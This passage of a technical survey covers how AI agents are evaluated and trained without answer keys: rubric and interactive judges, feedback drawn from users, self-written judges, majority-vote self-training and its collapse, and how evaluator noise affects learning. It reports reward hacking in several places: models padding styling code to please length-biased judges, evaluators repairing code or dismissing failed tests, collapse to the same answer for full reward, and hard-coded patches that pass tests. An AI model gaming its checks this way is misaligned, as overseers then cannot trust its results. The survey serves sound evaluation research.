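|---|---|
| No training | 41.8 |
| One general rubric written by people | 42.9 |
| Rubrics written by GPT-5 for each question | 43.4 |
| Rubrics from the trained model | 49.3 |

The agent and its workflow were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the quality of the rubrics matters. But the trained rubrics were supposed to capture human preferences, and because language models graded the benchmark, the final test did not measure which reports people preferred.

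Tian and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write rubrics for about 50,000 questions about images. Training on both the rubrics and the final answer gave better results than training on the answer alone, especially on questions that require knowledge or reasoning from visual details. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a consistent result, in which combining checkable rewards with rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. However, the judge in Tian and colleagues' system is not given the image. It compares the response with the text of each criterion, so it will miss an invented detail that no criterion mentions.

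Model-written rubrics also tend to be too easy. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, compared rubrics from three models with human-revised versions on 200 training tasks. The revised rubrics were generally stricter, mainly because people tightened vague or permissive criteria. GPT-5.1's rubrics came closest to them, with a weighted average difference in scores of 0.115. When GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics repeatedly, they differed from each other by about as much (0.120).

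### A judge that operates the web page

*The Verification Horizon* describes three evaluators for software that tests cannot fully evaluate. For web pages, the Qwen team began with a static judge, which scored the code and screenshots against a checklist averaging 26 items. Across 671 tasks, it ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91. But when comparing two pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, which is low even if ties explain part of it. The version of the judge whose model ranking was closest to people's also agreed with them least often on pairs of pages. Training depends on these pairwise comparisons, because the update rule has to rank attempts at the same task.

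Screenshots also cannot show whether a menu opens or a form accepts a date. The team therefore built an interactive judge that works in three stages:

1. A planner reads the task and the structure of the page, and writes a complete list of clicks, scrolls and keystrokes.
2. A browser carries out the list and records what happens.
3. A model scores frames from the recording, along with the code, against the rubric.

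Writing the whole list of actions at once takes less computation than choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one, and it avoids errors that build up from step to step. But the agent cannot adjust the list if an early click does something unexpected.

The team had an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus make four attempts at each task, let the interactive judge choose the best, and trained the model on the chosen attempts. The model's score in the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1,509 to 1,545. The human evaluation is the better evidence, since the interactive judge appears to grade the automated benchmark too. Training on randomly chosen attempts might also have produced some of the gain, and the results don't show how much the judge's choices added because both compare the model only with its version before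 this training.

### Feedback from users

Users know best whether work meets their requests, but they rarely give scores. The Qwen team therefore extracted users' opinions from conversations between the company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant. A language model labelled each reply as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding the opening requests, 3.5% of replies expressed approval, 20.0% rejection and 76.6% neither. Satisfied users usually just moved on to the next request.

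Discarding the rejected work hurt performance, perhaps because a response that a user rejects for one error can still contain a lot of competent work. On average across three SWE-bench collections, a model that imitated all the conversations scored 41.8%, while one that ignored every rejected passage scored 37.2%. Reducing the weight of those passages by a fifth raised the score to 44.4%.

The team got better results from a method that actively pushes the model away from rejected passages. For each passage S, it computes how much more probable the passage has become since training began:

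r(S) = Σ_t log( π_θ(y_t) / π_ref(y_t) )

Each token's probability here depends on the conversation before it. Training then minimises

−σ( β [r(S) − z] ) for approved passages, and −σ( −β [r(S) − z] ) for rejected ones

where z is a running average of r and β sets the strength of the preference. Approved passages become more probable relative to that average, and rejected ones less. Unlike DPO, the method does not need two responses to the same request, which users rarely see. The model learns from neutral passages by ordinary imitation.

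Compared with plain imitation of the same conversations, this method raised the score on Aone-bench, a private benchmark of software tasks, by 13.3 points, from 14.8% to 28.1%. It raised the score on the public SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 points. Because the conversations were the same, the difference comes from how the method used the feedback. The smaller gain is probably a better guide for other developers, since Aone-bench belongs to the engineers' company and may resemble their daily work. Users can't reject a fault they don't notice, so a hidden security flaw would usually count as neutral or even approved.

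### An autonomous evaluator for whole projects

The Qwen team used an agent to evaluate software projects that another agent writes from a description. The evaluator turns the description into a checklist, inspects and runs the project, and returns the share of items that pass and an overall score.

Early versions of the evaluator were too generous. They often read the code without running it, or tested single functions in a project that could not start. Sometimes they repaired the code before grading it, or dismissed failed tests as unimportant. When instructed to run its own tests, the evaluator picked the best attempt 57.9% of the time. Adding instructions against the other faults raised this to 67.4%, but a still longer set of rules lowered it to 59.6%. The team concludes that too many rules overwhelm the model, although some of the drop may be noise.

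The team prefers the overall score to the checklist's pass rate, saying the score correlates much better with the results of the original project's tests. But in the team's own figures, the pass rate correlated better under three of the five sets of instructions, and the overall score under the other two.

The evaluator's effect on training was positive but modest. The team fine-tuned a model that scored 11.4 before training:

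| Training data | Projects | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.6 |
| Evaluator's selection | 9,139 | 23.5 |
| All projects that passed simple checks | 19,050 | 24.8 |

Most of the improvement came simply from training on a stronger model's projects. Using the evaluator to select projects added 1.9 points, while training on all of them added 3.1 but took more computation.

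### Metrics from people's comments

Writing a rubric requires someone to anticipate what will matter. Watching an agent work and saying what went wrong is easier. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn such comments into metrics, starting from remarks like one person's that an agent had failed to select the iPhone 14 or 15 from a menu. A language model splits each comment into separate points and links each point to what the agent did. Another model then groups similar points into metrics, such as whether the agent uses the right buttons and menus, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. A judge can then mark new attempts as good, bad or not applicable on each metric.

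The system chooses metrics by coverage, the share of people's points that match one of the judge's verdicts, and redundancy, the share of the judge's verdicts that no person mentioned. It generates 20 sets of metrics and keeps the least redundant of those within one percentage point of the best coverage. Six to ten metrics were usually enough. Coverage reached 88% on two collections of web tasks but only 60% on a more varied set of social situations. It fell by less than five points on comments that the system had not used, and by up to 30% without the examples of good and bad behaviour.

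The verdicts may be right even when redundancy is high, because people mention only what strikes them. Each attempt also received just one comment, in most datasets from one of five of the paper's authors, so the metrics may reflect what a few researchers notice. The method is promising as a source of training signal, since each comment took less than five minutes. In a difficult text game, Zhu and colleagues improved an agent's performance by over 20% in three rounds, with comments on 18 attempts per round.

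### Biases in the judges

Judges commonly have a bias toward longer outputs. When the Qwen team trained models on scores from static judges, the models wrote more and more styling code and scripts, which raised their scores without making the pages better. With the interactive judge, length stayed stable and scores on test tasks were higher, because code that has no effect in the browser doesn't raise the score. Reports can't be tested by running them, as web pages can. Specific criteria make a judge less likely to reward a report for merely seeming thorough, but a longer report can still meet more criteria, so a weighted sum may still reward length unless the rubric also penalises padding.

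Judges also tend to be lenient. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GPT-4o mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues used, with the majority vote of a panel of other judges. On medical questions, 10.3% of its verdicts on individual criteria were false passes and 6.8% were false fails. On science questions, 19.8% were false passes and 4.4% were false fails.

How much a lenient judge harms training depends on the update rule. If the judge adds the same amount to every score, GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean, and the model learns the same thing. But the same leniency lets more bad attempts pass a fixed cut-off, such as the score of 8 that the Qwen team required of software projects. Leniency towards only some faults harms both methods because it changes how the attempts rank.

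Asking the judge to be stricter helps little. In the Qwen team's test of static judges, a stricter prompt lowered the scores but left the ranking of the models unchanged, and raised agreement with people on pairs of pages by only one or two points. Giving the judge something to compare the attempt with works better. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, a reference answer improved the trained model by 7.8 points. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues similarly give the judge source material that the model in training never sees. Reference answers would help most with new research questions, but these have none until someone has done the research.

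Researchers have also reported that some judges favour text written by the same model. None of the training experiments above isolates this effect, but it could have affected several of them. Sun and colleagues' judge shares its weights with the agent, and the Qwen team used one model both to write the software projects and to select them. The bias matters less when all the attempts come from one model, because it then raises nearly all their scores. It is a bigger problem when a judge compares different models, or an agent's new version with its old one. The usual remedy is to use a judge from another model family or a panel of several judges. That should remove a preference for one model's style, but it won't correct errors that all the judges share.

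## Signals an agent can produce without an answer key

Physicians' rubrics, expert preferences and users' replies all come from people. An agent working in a company may have none of these, and so nobody to tell it whether it handled a customer's request properly. If it already runs on the strongest model available, there is no better model to judge its work either.

Without an answer key, an agent can get a signal by checking its environment after an attempt, for instance by querying a database it was supposed to change. It can also reward answers that many of its attempts share, or that it gives with confidence. Checking the environment brings in facts that the model's weights don't contain. Training on agreement or confidence can improve a model, at least for a while, even though both signals come entirely from the weights.

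### Judges that the agent writes for itself

*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) describes SelfSuite, a Microsoft system in which the agent's own model writes the evaluator. Before deployment, the model reads the policy document, the list of tools, a summary of the environment and three sample tasks without answers. It then writes one to three judges, each with its own criterion, such as whether the agent followed the policy. It also sets the pass mark and decides which judges can veto an attempt. The judges stay fixed after that.

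Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking, and the agent says it has done so, but the booking is still active. A judge that reads only the conversation would probably pass the attempt. SelfSuite also runs read-only queries on the airline's records, so its judges can detect the error. When an attempt fails, the system condenses the judges' reasons into one instruction and the agent tries once more. The system submits whichever attempt passed. If neither did, it submits the first unless the second scores at least 0.30 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

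Asgari and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.5 on AppWorld and on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They compared it with ACE, the playbook method, which here graded its own attempts. The figures are average success rates over five repeats, each with 25 tasks per benchmark:

| Method | tau2-bench | AppWorld | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
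| Plain agent | 74.4% | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| ACE | 71.2% | 91.2% | 81.2% |
| ACE with ten expert labels | 77.6% | 90.4% | 84.0% |
| SelfSuite | 78.4% | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| SelfSuite with ten expert labels | 79.2% | 89.6% | 84.4% |

Without labels, SelfSuite scored 6.0 points higher than the plain agent, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 12.3. In a second set of five repeats, the lead was 7.8 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 15.1. SelfSuite did better than ACE on tau2-bench, where an agent that breaks the airline's policy gets no error message. ACE did better on AppWorld, where it already had a good signal from running its code.

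The researchers then removed one component at a time. Only the retry clearly mattered. Without it, the success rate fell in every repeat, by 7.8 points overall and by 14.9 on tau2-bench. That loss is as large as SelfSuite's lead over the plain agent. A single judge with no task-specific brief did about as well as the more elaborate set. Removing the memory lowered the success rate by 6.4 points on average, but the effect varied so much between repeats that it could be noise. When compared with the plain agent, SelfSuite also had the advantage of more computation, because the plain agent makes only one attempt.

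The retry works because the judges are very strict. In one full run, they passed 6% of the airline tasks, although the agent completed 66% of them. Each environment had between 0 and 10 false passes, but dozens to hundreds of false fails. A false fail only leads to an extra attempt, and the rule for choosing between attempts usually keeps a good first one. The same verdicts would make poor training data, since they would label most of the airline successes as failures. The method also assumes that the agent can try twice and submit one result, which is possible in a simulation but usually not in a live conversation with a customer.

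A company can often get a few verdicts from the expert who sets up the agent. Asgari and colleagues simulated this with ten labelled tasks per environment. They used six to propose changes to the choice of judges, the vetoes and the pass mark, and the other four to decide whether to adopt them. Success rose by 2.0 points (interval 0.2 to 3.8), or one more task in each repeat of 50. The labels probably didn't cause this, because the procedure changed the judges only for the shop, and most of the gain came from AppWorld, where it changed nothing. The gain more likely came from chance, or from the labelled version keeping one set of judges while the unlabelled version wrote a new set for each repeat.

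ACE gained 2.8 points when it used the ten labels to start its playbook, but the gain was not statistically significant. In the researchers' own version of ACE, even a correct verdict on every task brought no improvement over self-grading. The quality of the verdicts therefore probably didn't limit the playbook on these benchmarks.

### Checking disputed claims against the files

SelfSuite uses the environment to determine whether an attempt failed. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses it to determine, for each claim, which of several attempts to trust. The agent makes ten attempts at a task such as writing a financial report. The same model then verifies them with access to the source files but not to the grader.

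In one example, the task is to find a company's revenue for the 2025 financial year. Two attempts take €100 million from a draft, a third takes €120 million from the final report, and all three label the figure as dollars. One copy of the model, the disagreement resolver, checks the version history and finds that the final report replaced the draft. Another, the consensus challenger, looks for mistakes that all the attempts share and finds from the source's metadata that the currency is the euro. A third combines the findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it.

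A simple vote would have got both points wrong. Zhang, Han and colleagues measured how often this happens when Claude Opus 4.8 works on tasks from banking, law and consulting. When all ten attempts gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one had the right value in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%.

The average scores on five benchmarks of office work show what each kind of check is worth:

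| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Same model picks the best by reading | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Same model picks with access to the files | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness picks | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness picks and corrects | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Benchmark's grader picks the best | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Reading the attempts added almost nothing. About half of VeriHarness's gain in selection came from access to the files, and the rest came from the division of labour together with a library of human-written checking procedures. The total gain was still less than a third of what perfect selection would have achieved.

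Most of the gain from selection came from cases where the attempts disagreed. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, selection with Opus beat the average attempt by 6.1 points in those cases and by 0.6 when all the attempts gave the same answer. The challenger never rejected a correct shared claim, but it missed many wrong ones. In about 70% of the wrong claims it missed, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result but missed an error in a later step.

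VeriHarness improves the current report without changing the agent. The researchers also got the verifier to write better checking procedures for itself. Starting from an empty library, it gained 11.0 points on held-out tasks from the same three professions. But this learning needed an answer key, because the verifier read the grader's item-by-item verdicts on its failures.

### Voting among the agent's own attempts

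Many questions come with no files to check. A developer can then let the agent's attempts vote, and give a reward of 1 to each attempt that matches the most common answer. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem. Five answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 20. The group-relative rule turns the votes into these advantages, compared with those from an answer key:

| Answer | Attempts | Vote | Key, if 12 is right | Key, if 15 is right |
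|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 2 | −1.29 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 20 | 1 | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

The vote gives each attempt the same advantage as the answer key would if 12 is right. But if 15 is right, seven of the eight attempts get an advantage with the wrong sign, and the error is largest for the correct ones.

For a problem on its own, this process has only one outcome. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, considers a problem with two possible answers and three attempts per update. If the model gives one answer with probability p, the average push on that answer's log-odds is proportional to

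F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is +0.048 at p = 0.6 and −0.048 at p = 0.4, so the leading answer always gains. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that the probability of the most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, observed that training on majority votes corrected some answers that most of a model's attempts had got wrong. This conflicts with the account above, on which voting could only make a model more consistent. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes and tested it on 134 hard problems outside the training set. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 updates, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce.

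Their explanation is that problems share the model's weights. Each update sums the contributions of 256 problems, and a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output. What matters is how the contributions add up. If B contributions have typical length s and the average cosine between pairs is ρ, the squared length of their sum is

B s² [1 + (B − 1)ρ]

Wilson and colleagues measured a ρ of about 0.022 for contributions from correct answers on problems where the majority was right, and about 0.0002 for the errors that voting introduced on problems where the majority was wrong. The sum of 256 correct contributions is about 41 times as long as a single one, while the sum of 256 errors is about 16 times as long, which is what unrelated directions would give. Correct solutions to different problems share features such as careful algebra, while the errors of wrong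 majorities tend to differ from problem to problem.

Training with an answer key still improved the model more than training with voting. On MATH-500, first-try accuracy rose by 23.7 points with voting and 26.2 with the key. But the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts rose by only 2.6 points with voting, compared with 9.9 with the key. So voting mostly trained the model to give on its first try the answer it would have reached by majority anyway. The model comes from the Qwen family, in which even random rewards have produced gains, and Wilson and colleagues did not train a model with random rewards for comparison.

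### From agreement to collapse

Training on votes for too long can ruin a model. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports runs in which the reward suddenly jumped while accuracy on held-out problems collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a small Qwen model after 846 updates. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a problem about a spinning wheel. Every attempt earned the full reward because they all answered 0.

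Milder forms of this problem appear earlier. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that training a model on the 2024 AIME problems with voted answers raised the agreement between its attempts much faster than training with true answers did, with no matching gain in accuracy.

The number of training problems matters, in a surprising direction. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but went wrong consistently with 512 or more. Ding offers an explanation. Some of a model's parameters affect one problem, while others move all answers the same way, like a general preference for the answer 0. With N problems, the parameters specific to each one get 1/N of the training signal, but the shared ones collect the signal from all of them. A larger set therefore slows the process that settles each problem on its own answer, and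 gives the shared preference longer to grow. In Ding's model, collapse begins above a critical number of problems,

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² G)

where λ is how strongly the shared parameters move each answer, δ is the small random imbalance that starts the drift, and G is larger when the model begins less sure of its answers. Doubling λ cuts the safe number of problems to roughly a quarter.

Simulations matched the formula. In a small neural network of the kind language models use, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The theory was much worse at predicting individual runs of that network, where it was right no more often than if it had predicted collapse every time.

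Ding's result seems to contradict Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors cancel in a large and varied batch. The results probably differ because Wilson and colleagues analysed only the first 20 updates. Even there, the errors of successive updates overlapped slightly and added up a little faster than unrelated errors would, so a shared preference too weak to matter after 20 updates may dominate after several hundred.

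### Confidence and the likelihood of a reference

A vote needs answers short enough to match, which rules out reports. Confidence rewards avoid this because they score a single attempt from the model's own probabilities. Intuitor, a method from 2025, rewards "self-certainty":

C(y) = (1/T) Σ_t KL( U ‖ π_θ(· | x, y_<t) )

Here T is the number of tokens in attempt y, U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and KL measures how far the model's prediction is from U. The reward rises as the model concentrates its probability on fewer next tokens. It is useful only to the extent that the model's predictions are more concentrated when its answers are correct.

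Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine between the average update from each reward and the update from true answers, where 1 means that both push the weights in the same direction. On a small Qwen model, majority voting reached 0.997 and Intuitor 0.902, or 0.969 after a correction for length. With the same correction, Intuitor reached only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models. Intuitor favours confident-sounding attempts on every problem, so its errors share a direction and do not cancel out.

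Confidence also seems to be a poor reward for open-ended tasks. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a confidence reward called RLSC. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of answers to general questions, went from 52.4% to 52.1%. They suggest that concentrating probability on the model's most likely response reduces the variety that writing tasks need.

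Likelihood rewards also read the model's probabilities, but for an answer that somebody else supplied. The model writes reasoning z about question x, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the reference answer y*, for example

r(z) = log π_θ(y* | x, z)

Reasoning that makes the reference more probable receives a higher reward. This gives partial credit, and the developer doesn't need a program that recognises correct answers in different wording. But the method still needs a reference, and Ou and colleagues point out that writing and summarisation tasks usually have none, or only poor ones. Even if a developer had a good reference report on wood stoves, the reward would favour reasoning that makes that particular text likely, and an equally good report with the opposite recommendation would receive little reward.

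### A checker trained on agreed answers

Majority answers are most often wrong where few attempts agree. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, therefore train one model both to solve problems and to check solutions, and treat each problem according to the level of agreement:

- Where agreement is high, the majority answer serves as the label for both roles, so the checker practises on answers that are probably right.
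- Where agreement is low, the checker examines the leading candidates several times each. The most common candidate that wins over half of its checks becomes the label. If none does, the model skips the problem.
- In between, the majority answer stands, because checking brought almost no improvement there.

The method also rewards correct attempts of unusual length on high-agreement problems, to keep the solutions varied. Averaged over six benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base scored as follows:

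| Training | First attempt correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 63.3% |
| Majority vote | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| Vote with trained checker | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| True answers | 45.6% | 70.2% |

Plain voting barely improved the model's first-attempt score and lowered its score over 16 attempts by 12 points, so the model had lost solutions it could previously find. The full method avoided this loss and performed nearly as well as training with true answers. The checker's contribution is harder to determine. On low-agreement problems, its labels were at best a little over five points more accurate than majority labels, and the reward for varied lengths probably explains part of the remaining improvement.

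Li and colleagues also report that a version trained on self-made labels, with an extra final phase and a reward for variety, scored 2.5 points higher on three benchmarks than a run trained on true answers. The comparison run had neither addition, so the result doesn't show that self-made labels are better than true ones.

The method relies on high agreement as a sign of correctness. That is a fair assumption for competition mathematics, but much less so for professional work, where Zhang, Han and colleagues found that a third of unanimous values were wrong. A checker trained on such labels would learn to approve the shared mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that safeguards of this kind reduce the bias but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

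### One model in every role

For open-ended tasks, a model can compare its own attempts instead of counting identical answers. Ou and colleagues have a model write four responses and judge every pair. They reward each response for its share of wins and each judgment for fitting the overall ranking. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. But the reward for judgments favours consistency, so a model that consistently preferred flattery would still receive the full reward.

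Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, extend this to long research tasks. In their method, published in October 2026, one model also designs the way it works. A workflow is a text that divides a task among several copies of the model and specifies what each copy does, in what order, and what it passes on. One cycle has four steps:

1. The model proposes a workflow for a task, and copies of it carry the workflow out.
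2. The model compares the result with the best one so far, keeps the better workflow and uses its own criticism to propose another.
3. It runs the best workflow for each task 18 times and ranks the results in a tournament.
4. It trains on the records of the 15 highest-ranked runs, with the workflow removed from the prompt, so that it learns to work this way unprompted.

The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B for two cycles on eight tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which took no part in the training, then compared the trained model's work with the original model's on three other tasks. They preferred the trained model in 53.9% of judgments after one cycle and 69.9% after two. Three tasks are very few, but scores also rose on four public research benchmarks, for example from about 29% to 32% on ScienceAgentBench. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line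 work, the score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, a difference within the noise.

The model also became a better judge, although it had trained only on doing the tasks. Its agreement with the two outside models rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%. This is encouraging, but the outside models are also judges and may share some of its biases.

Lee and colleagues argue that the proposer limited the speed of improvement more than the evaluator did. Replacing only the evaluator with GPT-5.5 improved the search for workflows less than replacing both the evaluator and the proposer. Even with the original model in every role, the search eventually found workflows whose results the outside models unanimously preferred on 11 of 12 tasks. A model with mediocre judgment can apparently still recognise a clear improvement.

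Much of the training signal came from extra work. Runs with several copies of the model produced about 2.4 times as many tokens as runs with one, and the outside models preferred their results in 85% of comparisons. Training then made the model hand work to a copy of itself much more often, from 1 of 110 runs originally to 87 after two cycles.

### Where new information comes from

Once the weights and the question are fixed, more votes only measure more precisely which answers the model tends to give. They cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. The methods differ in what else they consult:

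| Signal | What comes from outside the model | Mistakes it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| SelfSuite's judges | The records after the attempt | Failures that leave no trace in the records |
| VeriHarness | Source files, and checking procedures written by people | Shared errors where the verifier doesn't look |
| Majority vote | Only the questions | Errors that most attempts share |
| Confidence | Only the questions | Errors the model is sure of |
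| Likelihood of a reference | The reference answer | Errors in the reference |
| Multi-agent self-supervision | Data, and results of the programs the agents run | Flaws the model misses both as author and as judge |

A model can still improve without new facts, because a single attempt rarely uses everything it has learned. Making several attempts, checking the work separately or dividing it better can produce better work than the model's usual first try, and training can then raise its first tries to that level. When what the model learns from other problems carries over, it can even surpass its earlier majority answers, as it did on 13 of the 66 hard problems.

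Voting, confidence, and self-judgment can all miss a mistake that the model makes consistently. Suppose the bug agent treats every fourth year as a leap year. All its attempts at the calendar fix will accept 29 February 2100, a date that does not exist. The vote will be unanimous, the model's confidence will be high, and the model will approve the patch when it acts as judge. A call to a standard date library would reveal the error, if something prompts the agent to make the call.

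For the wood-stove report, the agent can look up whether a cited study exists and what it measured, but no file or database settles whether cleaner air is worth the cost to households that heat with wood. On that question, the agent can learn only from its own judgment, and training on that judgment will make the reports more consistent whether or not it is sound.

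## How evaluator errors and noise affect improvement

Tests can reject correct patches, judges can accept invented sources, and an agent can score differently on two runs of the same benchmark. Some of these errors only slow an agent's improvement, while others stop it or make the agent worse.

### Wrong verdicts in weight training

Consider an evaluator that gives each attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Its true-pass rate is the share of good attempts that it passes, and its false-pass rate is the share of bad attempts that it passes. These rates are also the average scores of good and bad attempts, so good attempts outscore bad ones on average by

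J = true-pass rate − false-pass rate

If the bug agent's tests pass 80% of correct patches and 30% of faulty ones, J is 0.5. A perfect evaluator has J = 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality has J = 0. J is negative when bad attempts pass more often than good ones. For example, tests that require the original wording of an error message might pass 20% of correct patches but 30% of faulty ones.

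Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects training with GRPO. If p is the share of attempts at a task that are bad, training changes it at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J / s) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the scores, by which GRPO divides. Every factor except J is positive, so J alone sets the direction. Bad attempts die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. If J is zero, the model drifts without improving. To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights to write Python code and deliberately corrupted some of the verdicts. Accuracy on validation problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

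They conclude that noise changes the speed of learning but not where it ends, and estimate that training takes about twice as long when J is 0.5. Their equation implies a longer delay towards the end, because noise also changes s. If the evaluator misjudges 25% of good attempts and 25% of bad ones, learning is half as fast as with error-free verdicts when half of the attempts are bad, but only about a ninth as fast when 1% are bad. False fails cause most of this delay, because the evaluator keeps marking down good attempts when hardly any bad ones are left.

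The equation assumes that every bad attempt has the same chance of passing. Suppose that half of the bug agent's patches are good, 45% are ordinary failures and 5% return a fixed value for the one date in the tests. The tests pass 90% of the good patches, none of the ordinary failures and all of the fixed-value patches. The false-pass rate is then 10% and J is 0.8. Although J is high, training favours the fixed-value patches, because they score 1.0 on average and good patches score 0.9. Once the ordinary failures disappear, every remaining bad patch passes and J falls to −0.1.

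Errors cluster like this in real tests, though they don't always grow to dominate training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training on test suites that were too lenient but still had a positive J. The share of false passes did not grow in any of its three settings. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to code with real bugs. These bugs were concentrated in tasks that an average error rate would not have revealed, but that a developer could have identified in advance with static checks.

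### Choosing between attempts

Many improvement loops pick one attempt or candidate and drop the rest. For a choice between two attempts, the formula from Xu and colleagues follows from a short calculation. Only the share q of pairs in which exactly one attempt is adequate matters. A random choice finds the adequate attempt in half of those pairs, and an evaluator that is right with probability p finds it in a share p of them. Its gain over a random choice is therefore

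q (p − 1/2) = qJ / 2, where J = 2p − 1

With q = 0.4 and p = 0.75, this gives the ten percentage points of the earlier example. A perfect evaluator would gain twenty.

For a pass-or-fail evaluator, this J equals the earlier one. Let a be the true-pass rate and b the false-pass rate. The evaluator picks the attempt that passes, and picks at random if both or neither do. If its errors on the two attempts are independent, it is right with probability

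a(1 − b) + ½ [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b) / 2

so 2p − 1 = a − b. The tests that pass 80% of correct patches and 30% of faulty ones will therefore pick the better of two patches 75% of the time.

An evaluator's average accuracy can also mislead. Suppose a judge picks the better of two reports 95% of the time when the worse one lacks required content, but only 40% of the time when the worse one contains unsupported claims. If the agent's reports differ mainly in unsupported claims, the judge does worse than chance. Xu and colleagues therefore rank each evaluator by its J on the type of fault it handles worst.

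An evaluator that chooses the best of N attempts needs a numerical score. Let G be an attempt's true quality and P its score, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, and let ρ be the correlation between them. True quality then splits into a part that the score predicts and a remainder:

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

The evaluator picks the attempt with the highest P. If the remainder Z is independent of P, it averages zero for that attempt, so its expected quality is ρ times the expected highest P. A perfect evaluator would pick the attempt with the highest G. If G and P follow the same distribution, their expected highest values are equal, so the imperfect evaluator achieves ρ times the ideal gain. With eight normally distributed attempts, the ideal gain is about 1.42 standard deviations, and an evaluator with ρ = 0.5 achieves about 0.71.

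Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove this for independent attempts whose quality and score follow a joint normal distribution, which guarantees both conditions. Extra attempts can make up for a weak evaluator, but it takes many of them. An evaluator with ρ = 0.5 needs about 31 attempts to match a perfect evaluator that chooses from four.

Outside those conditions, the rule can overestimate or underestimate the gain. In artificial programming tasks, an evaluator with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 0.32 of the ideal gain when choosing from 4,096 programs. Real language-model judges with a correlation of 0.12 achieved 0.74 of the ideal gain with 32 attempts, because they ranked the best attempts well even though their scores fitted poorly overall. When Reddy M and Karmakar based the prediction on ranks instead of raw scores, the median error for the real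 judges was about 4%.

### Resolution

When the candidates are whole agents, the score is an average over many tasks, and noise becomes a major source of error. Language model output is partly random, so an unchanged agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time.

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that this noise is often the main obstacle for agents that improve their prompts, memories or code. They define an evaluation's resolution as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise. They hypothesize that improvement stalls because better candidates exist but the loop cannot identify them.

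Zeng and colleagues tested seven methods. Four change text the agent reads. GEPA rewrites prompts, SkillOpt-Lite and Trace2Skill write skill documents, and ReasoningBank stores memories. The other three, HarnessLens, Meta-Harness and AHE, edit the harness more broadly. The benchmarks were SpreadsheetBench, OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury bulletins), ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) and Terminal-Bench. They used six models, though not with every method and benchmark, and usually ran each combination eight times. They made 1,030 runs in total and evaluated each resulting agent 8 or 16 times.

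This repetition allowed them to split the variance of a reported score into two parts:

Var(score) = σ² + τ²

Repeated evaluations of the same agent give slightly different scores, and σ² is the variance of this noise. Repeated runs of the same method produce different agents, and τ² is the variance in their true quality. The standard deviation σ reached 3.7 points on three of the benchmarks and 4.5 on Terminal-Bench, while τ ranged from 0 to 12.3.

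Published differences are often smaller than this. In nine papers on such methods, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the 171 results included an estimate of variance, and only six were averages over more than one run.

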